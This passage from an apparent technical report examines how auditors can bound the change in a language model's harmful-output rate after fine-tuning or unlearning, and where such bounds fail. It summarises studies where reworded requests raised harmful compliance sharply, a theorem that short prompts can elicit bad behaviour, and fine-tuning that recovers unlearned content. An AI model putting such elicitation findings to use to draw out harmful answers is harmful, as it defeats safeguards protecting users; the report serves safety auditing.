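The limit could be near 10 percentage points only for the minimal-change training and the least risky data, and in both cases the total divergence could be much larger once every token is counted. At the first generated token, the minimal-change models had diverged by only 0.00046 and 0.00004 nats, which would give limits of 1.5 and 0.4 percentage points if later tokens were ignored.

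There is less evidence for unlearned models. The unlearning method PURGE has a reported divergence of 0.05 nats. This figure gives a useful limit only if it covers a whole answer, which is unclear. Outside safety training, the GPT-2 model fine-tuned to write positive film reviews had a whole-answer divergence of 6.76 nats, so even a small change of purpose can make Pinsker's inequality uninformative.

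### Bounding only the opening

Truncating every answer after k tokens is a form of processing, so by the data processing inequality, the KL divergence between the two models' first k tokens limits the shift in the probability of any event those tokens determine. By the chain rule, this divergence is the sum of the first k per-token terms. At 0.01 nats per token, the first ten tokens total 0.1 nats, so a compliance rate of 1% can rise to at most 8.1%, whereas the bound for a full 500-token answer allows it to rise to 100%.

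There is good evidence that a small set of tokens has a large effect on refusal. Wang and colleagues identified 50 tokens, including "I", "cannot" and "but", that a safety-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B favoured more than the version without that training did. The version without safety training gave harmful answers 33.5% of the time. Raising the scores of the 50 tokens throughout an answer cut that rate to 0.5%, while banning them increased it to 41.5%. Doing the same with 50 random tokens changed the rate by at most 1.5 percentage points.

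Their training method penalises a KL divergence over these tokens alone, with the reference model as the first argument, averaged over the positions of the training answers. This value can't replace the divergence of the opening, because the method rescales the reference model's probabilities to sum to 1 over the chosen tokens, which removes the information about how often that model uses any of them. A tester who wants a bound has to use the full next-token distributions.

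Fine-tuning often changes the opening of a reply most, so bounding only the opening may tighten the bound less than the shorter length suggests. In the forecast training of Qwen3-0.6B, the first token accounted for 1.35 nats.

A one-token bound also doesn't cover harm that begins later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from a 4-billion-parameter model playing their password game, before any fine-tuning. The password leaked in 388 of them, and in 170 of those (44%) it appeared only after the first token.

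Reasoning models make the opening harder to define. The decision to refuse may come after hundreds of tokens of reasoning, and the probability of the final answer's first token is a sum over every text that could precede it. The reasoning can also be harmful. Latif and colleagues had a judge label the reasoning and final answers separately. On one benchmark, the judge labeled VibeThinker-3B's reasoning unsafe for 20.8% of prompts and its final answers unsafe for 18.3%.

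### Using TV directly or grouping answers

The sampling margin of a direct TV estimate is the same for long and short answers, but the size of TV depends on how the change is spread over answers. Suppose 1% of the updated model's answers have a log ratio of 500 nats and the rest have a log ratio near zero. Then KL(P1‖P0) is about 5 nats, but TV is about 0.01. If instead every answer consists of 500 choices between two words, and the update raises the probability of one word in each choice from 50% to 57%, KL(P1‖P0) is again about 5 nats, but TV is about 0.88.

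Using TV directly therefore keeps the bound informative when an update changes a few answers a lot, but not when it slightly changes the wording of most answers. Direct TV also lacks KL's advantage for events that are very rare in the comparison model.

Much of the difference in wording is irrelevant to harm, and a tester can remove some of it by grouping answers before measuring. If all refusals count as one outcome, TV becomes

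TV = max(0, r1 − r0) + Σ max(0, P1(y) − P0(y))

where r0 and r1 are the two models' refusal rates and the sum runs over answers that are not refusals. Suppose the original model refuses 97% of harmful requests, and the updated model refuses 98% in entirely new words. Without grouping, TV is at least 0.98. With grouping, it is at most 0.03, because refusals alone make the two distributions overlap by 97%.

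This grouped bound applies to any event that includes either all refusals or none. It does not cover harmful events such as a refusal that reveals a dangerous detail, and it depends on separating refusals from other answers correctly. In this example it also gives no information beyond the refusal rate, because an updated model that refuses 98% of the time can give harmful non-refusals at most 2% of the time.

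Sorting all answers into a few categories, such as refusals, harmless answers and harmful answers, removes the effect of length. The tester needs only the text of the answers, and 10,000 answers from each model are enough to estimate each category's share to within about 1 percentage point with 95% confidence. However, the divergence between the two models' category shares bounds the change in probability only for whole categories or combinations of them. If the judge labels a new kind of harmful answer as harmless, such answers could grow from none to the entire harmless category without changing the measured divergence.

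## Checking that the bound covers real use

Suppose an audit of ordinary traffic measures a KL(P1‖P0) of 0.002 nats over whole answers. Pinsker's inequality then limits the change in the harmful output rate to 3.2 percentage points, which is tight enough to be useful. But the limit holds only for the audit's mix of prompts and standing instructions, for one answer at a time, and for the updated model as the developer left it, all of which real users can change.

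### Dangerous requests inside an average

The KL over a set of prompts is the average of the KLs on the individual prompts. If dangerous requests make up 0.1% of the audited prompts and the two models differ only on those, an overall average of 0.002 nats means an average of 2 nats on the dangerous requests. At 2 nats, Pinsker's inequality gives no useful limit, and even the exact bound allows the harmful output rate on those requests to rise from 1% to 58%. A group that makes up a share w of the prompts can have an average KL as high as 1/w times the overall average. To guarantee that the rate on the dangerous requests changes by at most 10 percentage points, the overall average would have to be no more than 0.00002 nats.

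Measuring total variation distance (TV) instead doesn't help, because the average TV can be 0.001 even when the two models have no answers in common on the dangerous requests, where the TV is 1.

The audit may also miss these requests altogether. A sample of 1,000 prompts from this traffic has a 37% chance of containing no dangerous request, in which case the estimated KL would be zero. Testers can avoid this by collecting dangerous requests separately and measuring the KL on them alone.

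Real traffic can also have a different mix of prompts from the audit. If no prompt is more than c times as common in real use as in the audit, each prompt's contribution to the average KL grows by at most a factor of c, so the KL in real use is at most c times the audited KL. With c = 5, an audited KL of 0.002 nats becomes at most 0.01 nats, and Pinsker's limit rises from about 3.2 to about 7 percentage points. If real use includes a kind of prompt that could not have appeared in the audit, c is infinite and the audit gives no limit.

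### Why a separate average can still hide bad cases

Even among dangerous requests, the average KL can be small when the model has changed a great deal on a few of them. By Markov's inequality, the share of prompts whose KL exceeds a threshold t is at most the average KL divided by t. If the average over dangerous requests is 0.02 nats, up to 4% of them could have a KL above 0.5 nats. At 0.5 nats, Pinsker's inequality allows the probability of a harmful output to change by up to 50 percentage points.

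Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) prove in *Beyond Average Safety* that the average alone cannot rule this out. If a quantity is never negative and averages at most μ, a share α of cases can exceed a threshold τ whenever ατ is less than μ. In the example, any share below 4% is therefore possible. The proof assigns a value just above τ to a share α of the cases and zero to the rest.

They want to limit how much fine-tuning lowers the log probability of each answer in a fixed set of safe answers, which is a different quantity from KL. Their training method is meant to ensure that at most 5% of these answers lose more than 0.1 nats. Counting violations gives no usable gradient, so the method replaces the count with a smoother quantity that is never smaller. With the settings in their main experiments, an answer that loses Δ nats contributes 10Δ, an answer that becomes more likely contributes zero,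 and the average contribution must stay below 0.05.

Dividing by 10 shows that this is a limit on the mean loss, which must stay below 0.005 nats with gains counted as zero. Markov's inequality then gives the 5% guarantee. The method is stricter than limiting an ordinary average because gains on some answers can't offset losses on others, and because the permitted average is very small. An auditor could use the same approach by first choosing the acceptable share of badly changed prompts, then calculating the limit on mean loss that guarantees it.

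Entesari and Fazlyab tested the method by fine-tuning models on ordinary tasks with harmful examples mixed in. The table shows results for Qwen 3.5 4B after training on film-review classification, with half of the training examples harmful. A classifier estimated the probability that each answer to 700 harmful prompts was harmful. The first column gives the share of answers scoring above 0.4, and the others give the median and upper-tail scores.

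| Model | Scored above 0.4 | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this fine-tuning | 35.0% | 0.296 | 0.738 | 0.961 |
| No defence | 54.6% | 0.446 | 0.890 | 0.992 |
| SafeGrad | 44.5% | 0.349 | 0.843 | 0.986 |
| AsFT | 37.1% | 0.287 | 0.774 | 0.965 |
| Their method | 34.0% | 0.272 | 0.726 | 0.947 |

SafeGrad adjusts any training step that conflicts with a KL-based safety term, and AsFT penalises weight changes that point away from the earlier safety training. With AsFT, the median score fell slightly but the 90th percentile rose, a rise that a typical case would not reveal.

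The evidence that controlling the tail caused the difference is weaker. The rival methods differ from the new method in many other ways, and the new method did not always do better in the tail. On the same task with the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, the 90th percentile rose from 0.781 to 0.836 with the new method and only to 0.800 with AsFT.

### A different system prompt

A model's answer depends on its whole input, including the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that a developer or operator places before the conversation. Latif and colleagues trained VibeThinker-3B with a system prompt that told it to refuse harmful requests. They tested it in chat without a system prompt, because people who download a model can leave such instructions out.

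The small KL in the training log therefore covers only answers given with the safety instruction. Suppose both versions of a model refuse a certain request in the same words 99% of the time when the instruction is present. Without the instruction, the original might comply 15% of the time and the updated model 60%, and the logged KL would not reflect that difference.

Latif and colleagues explain why training may leave room for such a difference. If u is a small change to the model's weights, the KL from the original model is approximately

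½ uᵀFu

Here F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the model's answer probabilities are to each change in the weights, averaged over the training prompts with the safety instruction attached. A change that barely affects answers to those prompts adds almost nothing to the KL, so the penalty does little to prevent it, even if it greatly affects answers in plain chat. Pinsker's inequality would apply to plain chat if someone measured the KL there, but the training log contains no such measurement.

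The study is an example of a bound that did not apply, but it does not show the bound missing an increase in harm, because the unsafe rate in plain chat hardly moved. However, with the training instruction in place, the average reward on 40 validation prompts rose from 0.845 after 50 training steps to 0.906 after 150, while plain chat showed no detectable improvement. The prompts and decoding settings also differed between these tests, so removing the instruction may not be the only reason for the different results.

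Training with the safety instruction can change plain chat by several points, as it did with ESPG, another method in the study. ESPG tries random changes to the weights, moves towards those that earn more reward, and pulls the weights back towards their original values at every step. Training with the same system prompt lowered the unsafe rate in plain chat from 15.4% to 9.9% (95% interval for the change, −7.6 to −3.5 points). This drop was welcome, but a KL measured only with the safety instruction would not have limited a rise either.

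ESPG limits how far the weights move, which has the advantage of not depending on a choice of prompts. Turning this into a limit on harm requires an estimate of how fast the unsafe rate can change as the weights move, which Latif and colleagues did not provide. That sensitivity may be very high, since Alkhatib and colleagues found that small changes to the weights of image classifiers altered most of their predictions.

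The comparison model's harmful output rate, p0, also depends on the context. Qwen3 models can answer directly or write out their reasoning first. With the same weights, turning reasoning on raised the share of unsafe final answers from 31.7% to 40.8% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 18.3% to 20.0% for the 8-billion-parameter model. An auditor who takes p0 from one mode and the divergence from the other has no valid bound for either. The auditor can easily avoid this by sampling answers in the mode and with the system prompt that people will use. If operators can write their own system prompts, the audit also needs a realistic sample of those.

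### Prompts that someone chooses

An average over prompts gives almost no weight to any single prompt, but someone who wants a harmful answer needs only one that works. Latif and colleagues reworded the harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark in 20 styles and recorded how often models complied.

| Model | Original requests | Most effective style |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.1% | 91.5% |
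| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.2% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.0% | 26.1% |

These rates come from the benchmark's own judge, which counted more answers as compliance than the study's main judge did for these models. The most effective style was also picked from 20 after the results were known. Even so, changing the wording alone raised Qwen's compliance by 78 points. A 3-point limit on an update's effect gives little assurance of safety if p0 can move that far.

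Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that, under certain assumptions, a prompt that brings out bad behaviour must exist. They score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and write the model's distribution over text, before any prompt, as a mixture of two components:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

P₋ is badly behaved and has weight α. The theorem has three assumptions:

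- α is greater than zero.
- After any prompt at all, the average score of the next sentence from P₋ is at most some negative number γ.
- Along text drawn from P₋, the KL divergence from P₋ to P₊ for the next sentence averages more than β, however much text has gone before.

Then, for any positive ε, there is a prompt after which the whole model's average score is below γ + ε. The length of prompt that the theorem guarantees to be enough, in sentences, is

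(1/β) × [log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4]

The proof uses how earlier text changes the weights of the components, much as evidence changes the probabilities of competing hypotheses. The weight of P₋ starts at α, but text that is much more likely under P₋ than under P₊ can raise that weight to nearly 1.

Because α appears only inside a logarithm, making the bad component much rarer protects little. Cutting α by a factor of a thousand adds 6.9/β sentences to the guaranteed length. Wolf and colleagues estimate that β is between 5 and 20 nats per sentence for two behaviours in Llama models, so the cut adds less than one and a half sentences. Even if a model produces harmful output on only one in a billion ordinary prompts, a short prompt can therefore still make the behaviour common.

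The theorem applies to a persistent pattern of bad behaviour that earlier text can make more likely, not to isolated random errors. The paper's abstract describes the result more broadly, as covering any behaviour that has a finite probability. If every sentence a model writes has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, whatever came before it, no prompt can raise that chance. That model doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions, because long runs of mostly harmful sentences become vanishingly rare, so no component with a fixed weight can behave badly at every length.

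We don't know whether real models contain such components, and Wolf and colleagues describe the mixture as one choice of model that can be analysed. Nobody has a natural way to extract the components from a trained network, so the experiments used separately fine-tuned models as stand-ins. With Llama 2 13B chat, the answers shifted towards the unwanted behaviour within a few sentences, roughly as the theory predicted. The experiments tested traits such as agreeableness and anti-immigration views, which are quite different from dangerous technical instructions.

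Under further assumptions, the same framework covers a protective system prompt. Such a prompt increases the length needed to elicit the bad behaviour in proportion to its own length, but doesn't make that behaviour unreachable. Choosing the best-behaved of n answers adds only (log n)/β sentences to the length needed. A strict limit on prompt length could therefore help in theory, though the formula gives only a sufficient length, and shorter prompts might also elicit the behaviour.

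Some guarantees hold on every prompt, including adversarial ones. Near access-freeness is defined over all prompts, and Anchored Decoding enforces its budget on whatever prompt it receives. But these guarantees limit the updated model's rate of harmful outputs on a prompt relative to the comparison model's rate on the same prompt. If a prompt makes the comparison model comply half the time, a maximum divergence of 0.01 nats still allows the updated model to comply just over half the time. A comparison model that lacks the dangerous knowledge is therefore more useful than one that has learned to refuse, because rewording a request cannot elicit information the model does not have.

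### Many answers to the same request

A user can also ask the same question again. By the chain rule, the KL for N independent answers is N times the KL for one, so for any event that depends on all N answers, Pinsker's inequality gives a limit of

√(N × KL / 2)

A KL divergence of 0.0002 nats per answer limits the shift in the probability of harm to 1 percentage point for a single answer. Over 100 answers, the total is 0.02 nats, and the probability that at least one is harmful can change by at most 10 points. At 10,000 answers, the bound reaches 100 points and no longer limits the shift.

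Knowing p0 gives a tighter result. Suppose the comparison model gives harmful answers 0.1% of the time. At 0.0002 nats, the exact ceiling on p1 is about 0.17%. These low rates add up when users can try many times. The chance of at least one harmful answer in 100 is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is 9.5% for the comparison model and at most 15.6% for the updated one. The update therefore adds at most about 6 points, and most of the risk was there before it.

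TV accumulates faster across answers. If TV is 0.01 for one answer, the bound for 100 answers is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. When a person writes each new prompt after reading the previous answer, the KL terms still add up, but each is now measured on a prompt that person chose, so the audited average no longer applies.

Unlearning tests that take one answer per question miss this risk. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes measuring the expected score of the most revealing of k answers to a question, where a higher score means the answer gives away more of the forgotten content. For a yes-or-no score, a tester estimates this by drawing more than k answers and calculating the chance that a random k of them include at least one leak. If 2 of 200 answers leak, a random 64 have a 54% chance of including at least one leak.

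The experiments covered unlearned models on TOFU, on the news dataset MUSE-News, and on WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge. Leakage rose sharply with k for almost all the methods and sampling settings. The ranking of methods mostly stayed the same, so a single greedy answer can often show which of two methods forgets more, but it gives a severe underestimate of how much either one leaks.

In one MUSE-News example, the answer is the number of a new bus route, 669, and the question mentions that the route replaces number 666. Models from three unlearning methods did not give the answer under greedy decoding, but each gave it at least once in 64 samples at the low temperature of 0.2. A model retrained without the article also gave it at least once when sampled this way, though it may have guessed a number similar to 666. Leakage above zero therefore does not prove that unlearning failed,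 and the retrained model's leakage at the same k is a fairer standard.

If leakage is measured by the highest score among k answers, which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on those answers, the unlearned and retrained models' expected leakage can differ by at most √(k × KL / 2). For this bound to guarantee a difference of at most 10 percentage points at k = 64, the KL must be at most about 0.0003 nats per answer on the forgotten questions.

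Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose a remedy called RULE. In each round of training, it samples several answers to every question the model should forget and adds those that leak most to the data to be unlearned. On TOFU, leakage stayed close to zero even with 128 answers per question. On MUSE-News, RULE did better than earlier methods for most values of k. Because RULE finds leaks by sampling, it can't correct an answer that is too rare to appear in the samples.

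### Later fine-tuning

A bound on the updated model's outputs doesn't cover later versions of the model, and further training can bring out knowledge that is still in the weights. Two models with zero divergence on every prompt can still respond differently to further training if one has dangerous knowledge but was trained to refuse to share it, and the other never had that knowledge.

Yin, Liu and colleagues (*Crossing the Margin Cliff*, 2026) measured how easily unlearned content returns. They took models from 14 unlearning methods on TOFU, fine-tuned each on 20 of the forgotten examples, and tested it on other forgotten examples held out from the fine-tuning. Every method's model recovered a substantial part of the held-out content. In the main tests, the word overlap between the models' answers and the correct ones averaged 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. Shared phrasing also raises this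 score, so 0.41 is not the share of facts recovered.

For each model before this training, Yin and colleagues took the most uncertain position in each answer and subtracted the log probability of the strongest competing token from that of the correct token. In 41 of 42 combinations of method and model size, this margin was higher than in a model retrained without the forgotten data, and its size predicted how much content returned. Comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one on the forgotten questions can therefore reveal a risk that content will return, but a close match does not rule it out.

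They explain that many unlearning methods stop lowering a forgotten token's probability once the token has become unlikely, while the part of the training that protects other knowledge continues to hold that probability up. Their correction keeps lowering it until the margin is at or below the retrained model's. This reduced the average overlap after the later fine-tuning from 0.41 to 0.18, but the model performed somewhat worse on the data it was supposed to keep.

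The corrected models did not match the retrained one, however. For the smallest Llama model, the margin finished about 31 nats below the retrained model's on average. That gap would worsen their score on a divergence measured against the retrained model, even though overshooting the retrained model's margin made them more resistant to relearning. Closeness to retraining and resistance to later training are therefore separate goals.

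Yin and colleagues also prove a limit on how far an attacker with a given training budget can raise the margin, under assumptions about the training. Unlike a bound between P0 and P1, this limit covers models that do not exist yet. It also depends on the attacker's budget, which the developer does not control after releasing the weights.

A developer who keeps the weights private can extend an existing bound to each new version. If P2 is the model after another update, then

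TV(P0, P2) ≤ TV(P0, P1) + TV(P1, P2)

so the limits on the harmful output rate add up from one update to the next. KL has no such rule, and a developer who has measured only KL must convert each step to TV first or measure the newest model against P0 directly. When other people fine-tune the model, somebody has to measure each resulting version, because the developer's original audit puts no limit on TV(P1, P2).

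## A worked audit, and when to count harmful outputs instead

An auditor can measure the updated model's harmful output rate, p1, without computing a divergence, by sampling answers and having a judge label them. We compare this method with a divergence bound in two invented cases. In both, the auditor draws 10,000 prompts from real use and samples one answer to each from the updated model. The comparison model is the original, whose harmful output rate, p0, is 2%, which we treat as known for now.

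### A small update

Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn one company's private documents and wants to know whether the update also changed how often the model gives harmful answers. We also assume that KL(P1‖P0) over whole answers is known to be 0.002 nats.

| Method | Floor on p1 | Ceiling on p1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pinsker's inequality | none | 5.2% |
| Exact, by solving the binary KL for p1 | 1.18% | 2.95% |

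By the exact limits, the update reduced harmful output by at most about 41% or increased it by at most about 47%. If the developer claimed that the update had halved harmful output, the auditor could reject the claim without reading any of the updated model's answers.

The same measurement applies to other events. If the original model reveals personal data in 0.1% of its answers, the updated model does so in at most 0.36%.

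### A large safety fine-tune

In the other case, a developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, which changes the wording of many answers. KL(P1‖P0) is 0.8 nats, and the auditor estimates a total variation distance (TV) of 0.31. The upper limit on p1 is 65% from Pinsker's inequality, 37% from the exact KL calculation, and 33% from the TV estimate, or 34% after allowing for sampling error. None of these methods gives a lower limit above zero. The limits can't show that the training reduced harmful outputs, and they can't rule out a fifteenfold increase.

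The auditor already has 10,000 answers from the updated model, so a judge can label them. The judge finds 30 harmful answers, a rate of 0.3%. The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval for the true rate runs from 0.20% to 0.43%. The upper end is the rate at which 30 or fewer harmful answers would have a 2.5% chance, and the lower end is the rate at which 30 or more would. Based on the upper end, the fine-tuning removed at least 78% of the harmful output.

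The distance bounds are so loose here because the fall from 2% to 0.3% accounts for only 0.011 of the 0.8 nats.

Counting also gives a narrower range than the KL divergence for the small update. If the judge labels 190 of the 10,000 answers harmful, the exact interval is 1.64% to 2.19%, which is about a third as wide. So when the auditor can name the harm and a judge can recognise it, the divergence adds little, even when it is small.

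### How uncertainty widens the range

In practice, the auditor would have to estimate both p0 and the divergence. Suppose 200 of 10,000 answers from the original model were harmful. The 95% interval for p0 is then 1.73% to 2.29%. To allow for this uncertainty, the auditor calculates the floor on p1 from the lower end of the interval and the ceiling from the upper end.

The divergence estimate can also miss rare answers. If these have a total probability of 0.0001 and a log ratio of 20 nats, they double the true divergence to 0.004 nats, but a sample of 10,000 answers has a 37% chance of including none of them.

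| Assumption in the small-update case | Floor on p1 | Ceiling on p1 |
|---|---|---|
| p0 = 2%, KL = 0.002 | 1.18% | 2.95% |
| p0 from 1.73% to 2.29%, KL = 0.002 | 0.98% | 3.30% |
| p0 = 2%, KL = 0.004 | 0.88% | 3.37% |
| p0 from 1.73% to 2.29%, KL = 0.004 | 0.71% | 3.75% |

The value of 0.004 is only an example, because a sample cannot give an upper limit on KL. It can give valid upper confidence limits on TV and on δ in the bound p1 ≤ e^ε p0 + δ. If the log ratios are normally distributed, a KL of 0.002 nats corresponds to a TV of about 0.025, and with 10,000 answers, its 95% upper limit is 0.029. With p0 at most 2.29%, the ceiling on p1 is 5.2%. If the auditor instead fixed ε at 0.15 before sampling, δ would average 0.0002, with an upper limit of 0.0008, and the ceiling would be 2.7%. This ceiling has at least 92.5% confidence, because the limit on p0 fails at most 2.5% of the time and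 the limit on δ at most 5%.

The (ε, δ) ceiling is lower than even the 2.95% ceiling from an exactly known KL divergence, so an auditor who has both models' probabilities should estimate δ as well as the KL divergence.

### Counting in general

Counting harmful outputs requires only a judge and text from the updated model. The confidence limit doesn't depend on the length of the answers or the size of the update.

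If none of n independent answers is harmful, the 95% upper limit is the rate p at which such a clean sample would have a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For 10,000 answers, p is 0.03%. Since p is approximately 3/n, showing that a rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million answers, all harmless.

The usual interval, the average plus or minus two standard errors, fails here because the standard error is zero when no answers are harmful. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) avoids this formula for probabilities near zero and uses bootstrapping, which resamples the data many times. But resampling 10,000 harmless labels yields only harmless labels, so a bootstrap interval would also have zero width. The exact binomial upper limit stays above zero even when no harmful answers are observed.

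### Probabilistic evaluation of unlearned models

Scholten and colleagues apply the exact binomial limit to one prompt at a time. They sample many answers to a question that the model should no longer be able to answer, label each as a leak or not, and calculate an upper limit on the probability that the next answer leaks. For graded scores between 0 and 1, such as word overlap with the correct answer, they add three measures:

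- an upper limit on the probability that an answer scores above x, valid for every x at once;
- an upper limit on the average score;
- an upper limit on the standard deviation of the scores.

The limit at every x is the observed share of answers above x plus a margin of √(log(1/α)/(2n)), where n is the number of answers and 1 − α is the confidence level. With 1,024 answers and 95% confidence, the margin is 3.8 percentage points, so the limit cannot fall below 3.8% even if no answer exceeds x. If the tester instead fixes one threshold in advance and no answer exceeds it, the binomial limit is 0.29%.

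During development, when a guarantee matters less than speed, they use the average score plus twice the standard deviation. This penalises a model whose answers leak little on average but occasionally leak a lot.

Averages over questions can also mislead. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that average leakage on TOFU was nearly the same under greedy decoding and sampling, although sampling substantially changed how the models behaved on individual questions. Under greedy decoding, 81% of the 400 questions showed no leakage.

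Scholten and colleagues' Harry Potter test counts an answer as a leak if it contains the relevant keyword, so it also counts lucky guesses. The test therefore supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that sampling recovers most, if not all, of the supposedly unlearned information.

The confidence level also applies to each prompt's limit separately. With 100 prompts and a 95% limit on each, up to five limits could be wrong on average. For all 100 to hold together with 95% confidence, each needs 99.95% confidence, which raises the limit for a prompt with 1,024 clean answers from 0.29% to 0.74%.

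To reduce leaks under sampling, Scholten and colleagues add a training term that makes the model's answers to the forgotten questions less varied. They also set the temperature to zero whenever the model's confidence in its answer is high. With a strong enough training term, the answers to those questions hardly varied, and the model's usefulness elsewhere was little affected. A single greedy answer is then much more representative of what the model outputs, but if that answer contains the forgotten information, the model will leak it every time.

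### A certificate for image models

In *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026) extend counting to prompts near a concept that an image generator should have forgotten, such as violence, an artist's style or a celebrity's face. Testers usually search for prompts that still produce the concept and report the share that succeed, but that share depends on how long they search. When Mansi and colleagues raised the search budget from 100 to 10,000 queries, the success rate against three unlearned models rose from 0% to 8%, 65% and 60%, and was still rising.

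Their alternative works on the text embedding, the list of numbers that represents a prompt inside the model:

1. Move the embedding of a prompt about the concept by a random amount along a direction associated with the concept.
2. Use one classifier to check that the new embedding still expresses the concept.
3. If it does, generate an image and use a second classifier to check whether the concept appears.

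The certified limit is the share of embeddings that fail step 2, plus the share of images that show the concept, plus both classifiers' error rates and four margins for sampling error. For violence in SDXL-Turbo before any unlearning, the sum at 99% confidence is

0.268 + 0.158 + 0.134 + 0.137 + 0.040 = 0.737

The classifier detected violence in only 15.8% of the images. Most of the 73.7% upper limit comes from counting every failed embedding as a leak and adding the classifiers' errors in full. Both steps are legitimate for an upper limit, but they make it a poor estimate of how often the model produces violent images.

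The certified limit was above the success rate of every attack in 32 of the 36 combinations of model, unlearning method and type of concept. In one of the other four, an attack on artistic styles removed from SD-Turbo by a method called MACE succeeded 50.2% of the time, against a limit of 42.7%. The theorem still holds, because it limits an average over random movements of the embedding, whereas an attacker searches for the worst prompt. Mansi and colleagues note that the successful prompts were mostly gibberish, but their claim that the limit holds uniformly over the whole neighbourhood of a concept is too strong.

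The sampling margins are also too small for a claim about new prompts. The certificate requires about 138,000 text samples, which Mansi and colleagues obtain by moving each of 600 prompts about 230 times. They argue that the movements are independent, which is enough for a guarantee about random movements of those 600 prompts. For other prompts about the same concept, the sample size is only 600, so the margin for the first term grows from 0.5 to 7.6 percentage points.

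### Correcting the count for judge errors

Adding a judge's whole error rate would swamp a harmful output rate of 0.3%, so it is better to correct the count. Let s be the share of harmful answers that the judge flags and f the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the flagged share of all answers is then s × p1 + f × (1 − p1). Solving for p1 gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

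p1 = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

In the large fine-tune, the judge flagged 0.3% of the answers. If it catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, the corrected rate is

(0.003 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001) = 0.22%

About 22 of the 10,000 answers are then harmful. The judge catches 20 of them and adds 10 false alarms.

When harm is rare, the correction depends heavily on f. If the judge wrongly flags 0.3% of harmless answers instead of 0.1%, the corrected rate is zero. Estimating f precisely takes many human labels. Suppose people confirm that 1,000 answers are harmless and the judge flags one of them. The 95% interval for f is 0.003% to 0.56%, so the corrected rate could be anywhere from zero to 0.33%, even before accounting for the other sources of error.

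An upper limit on p1 depends less on f. Suppose the judge also flags 180 of 200 answers that people labelled harmful, so that s is at least 85%. Using this bound, the lowest plausible f, and the highest plausible flagged share, 0.43%, we can say with at least 92.5% confidence that p1 is no more than 0.50%.

People can also read all 30 flagged answers to remove the false alarms. Misses are harder to find. If people read 1,000 unflagged answers and find no harm, up to 0.3% of the unflagged answers could still be harmful, which would be as many as the judge flagged.

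Comparing a model before and after an update requires s and f for both versions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, and that reusing one calibration across models assumes the judge makes the same errors on each. Safety fine-tuning could break this assumption by removing the blatantly harmful answers and leaving the subtle ones. If the judge catches only 45% of the updated model's harmful answers, the corrected rate doubles to 0.45%.

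### Rates too low to count

Importance sampling makes rare answers easier to observe by sampling from a different model, q, that gives them more often. Each harmful answer then counts in proportion to how likely it is under the model being tested:

p1 = average over y from q of [P1(y) / q(y)] × (1 if y is harmful, otherwise 0)

Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of one in 100,000 under the updated model and one in ten under q. Among 500 samples from q, about 50 are harmful, each with a weight of 0.0001, and the estimate is 50 × 0.0001 / 500, or one in 100,000. If we sampled directly from the updated model, we would need about 100,000 answers to get one harmful answer.

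In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) build q from the tested model. They weaken refusals by adding a vector to its internal activations, mix in some of the original model's token probabilities, and switch back to the original model after a set number of tokens. An automatic search chooses these settings. Across 313 harmful requests and five models, their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples per request but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a rate near one in 10,000.

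Many requests that the models refused under greedy decoding drew a harmful answer under repeated sampling. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful greedy answer to 1.6% of the requests, but 74.0% drew at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples. For Olmo 3 7B, the shares were 0.3% and 17.9%. Judge errors could inflate the larger figures, because a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests that drew only harmless answers.

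Importance sampling gives an unbiased estimate but not an upper limit. If q seldom produces a kind of harmful answer that the tested model does give, most samples will miss it and the estimate will be too low. Some estimates are also far too small to check by direct sampling. For one request, Angell and colleagues estimated Phi-4's rate at 5 in a trillion, while a reworded version had a rate of 0.15%. The method requires the model's weights.

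*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need a second model. It pauses generation at intervals and groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to become harmful. It then copies answers in the rare groups that seem more likely to become harmful, drops some in the common groups, and adjusts the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. For a small story-writing model with a toxic output rate of 1.24 in 100,000, the best version's estimates averaged 1.29 in 100,000 over 40 runs. This version was about twice as efficient as direct counting, but the standard deviation between runs was 2.0 in 100,000, so a single run gives little information about the true rate.

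This method can reuse its old samples when the definition of harm changes. Liu and colleagues tested this by lowering the score at which an answer counts as toxic. At the lowest threshold, most versions of their method estimated the new rate to within about 2%, while two methods that sample from a specially built distribution underestimated it by about 60%. Ordinary counting can also reuse its stored answers, because a new judge can relabel them.

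Rare prompts need a different approach from rare answers. In 2025, Jones and colleagues proposed scoring how close a model comes to failure on each test prompt, fitting a straight line to the highest scores on a suitable scale, and extending the line to the number of prompts expected in deployment. The forecast assumes that the trend continues beyond the test data and that the test contains the kinds of prompts that will cause the worst failures. Schwarzer and Niekum used the method on real prompts marked as toxic to predict the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

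### Choosing a method

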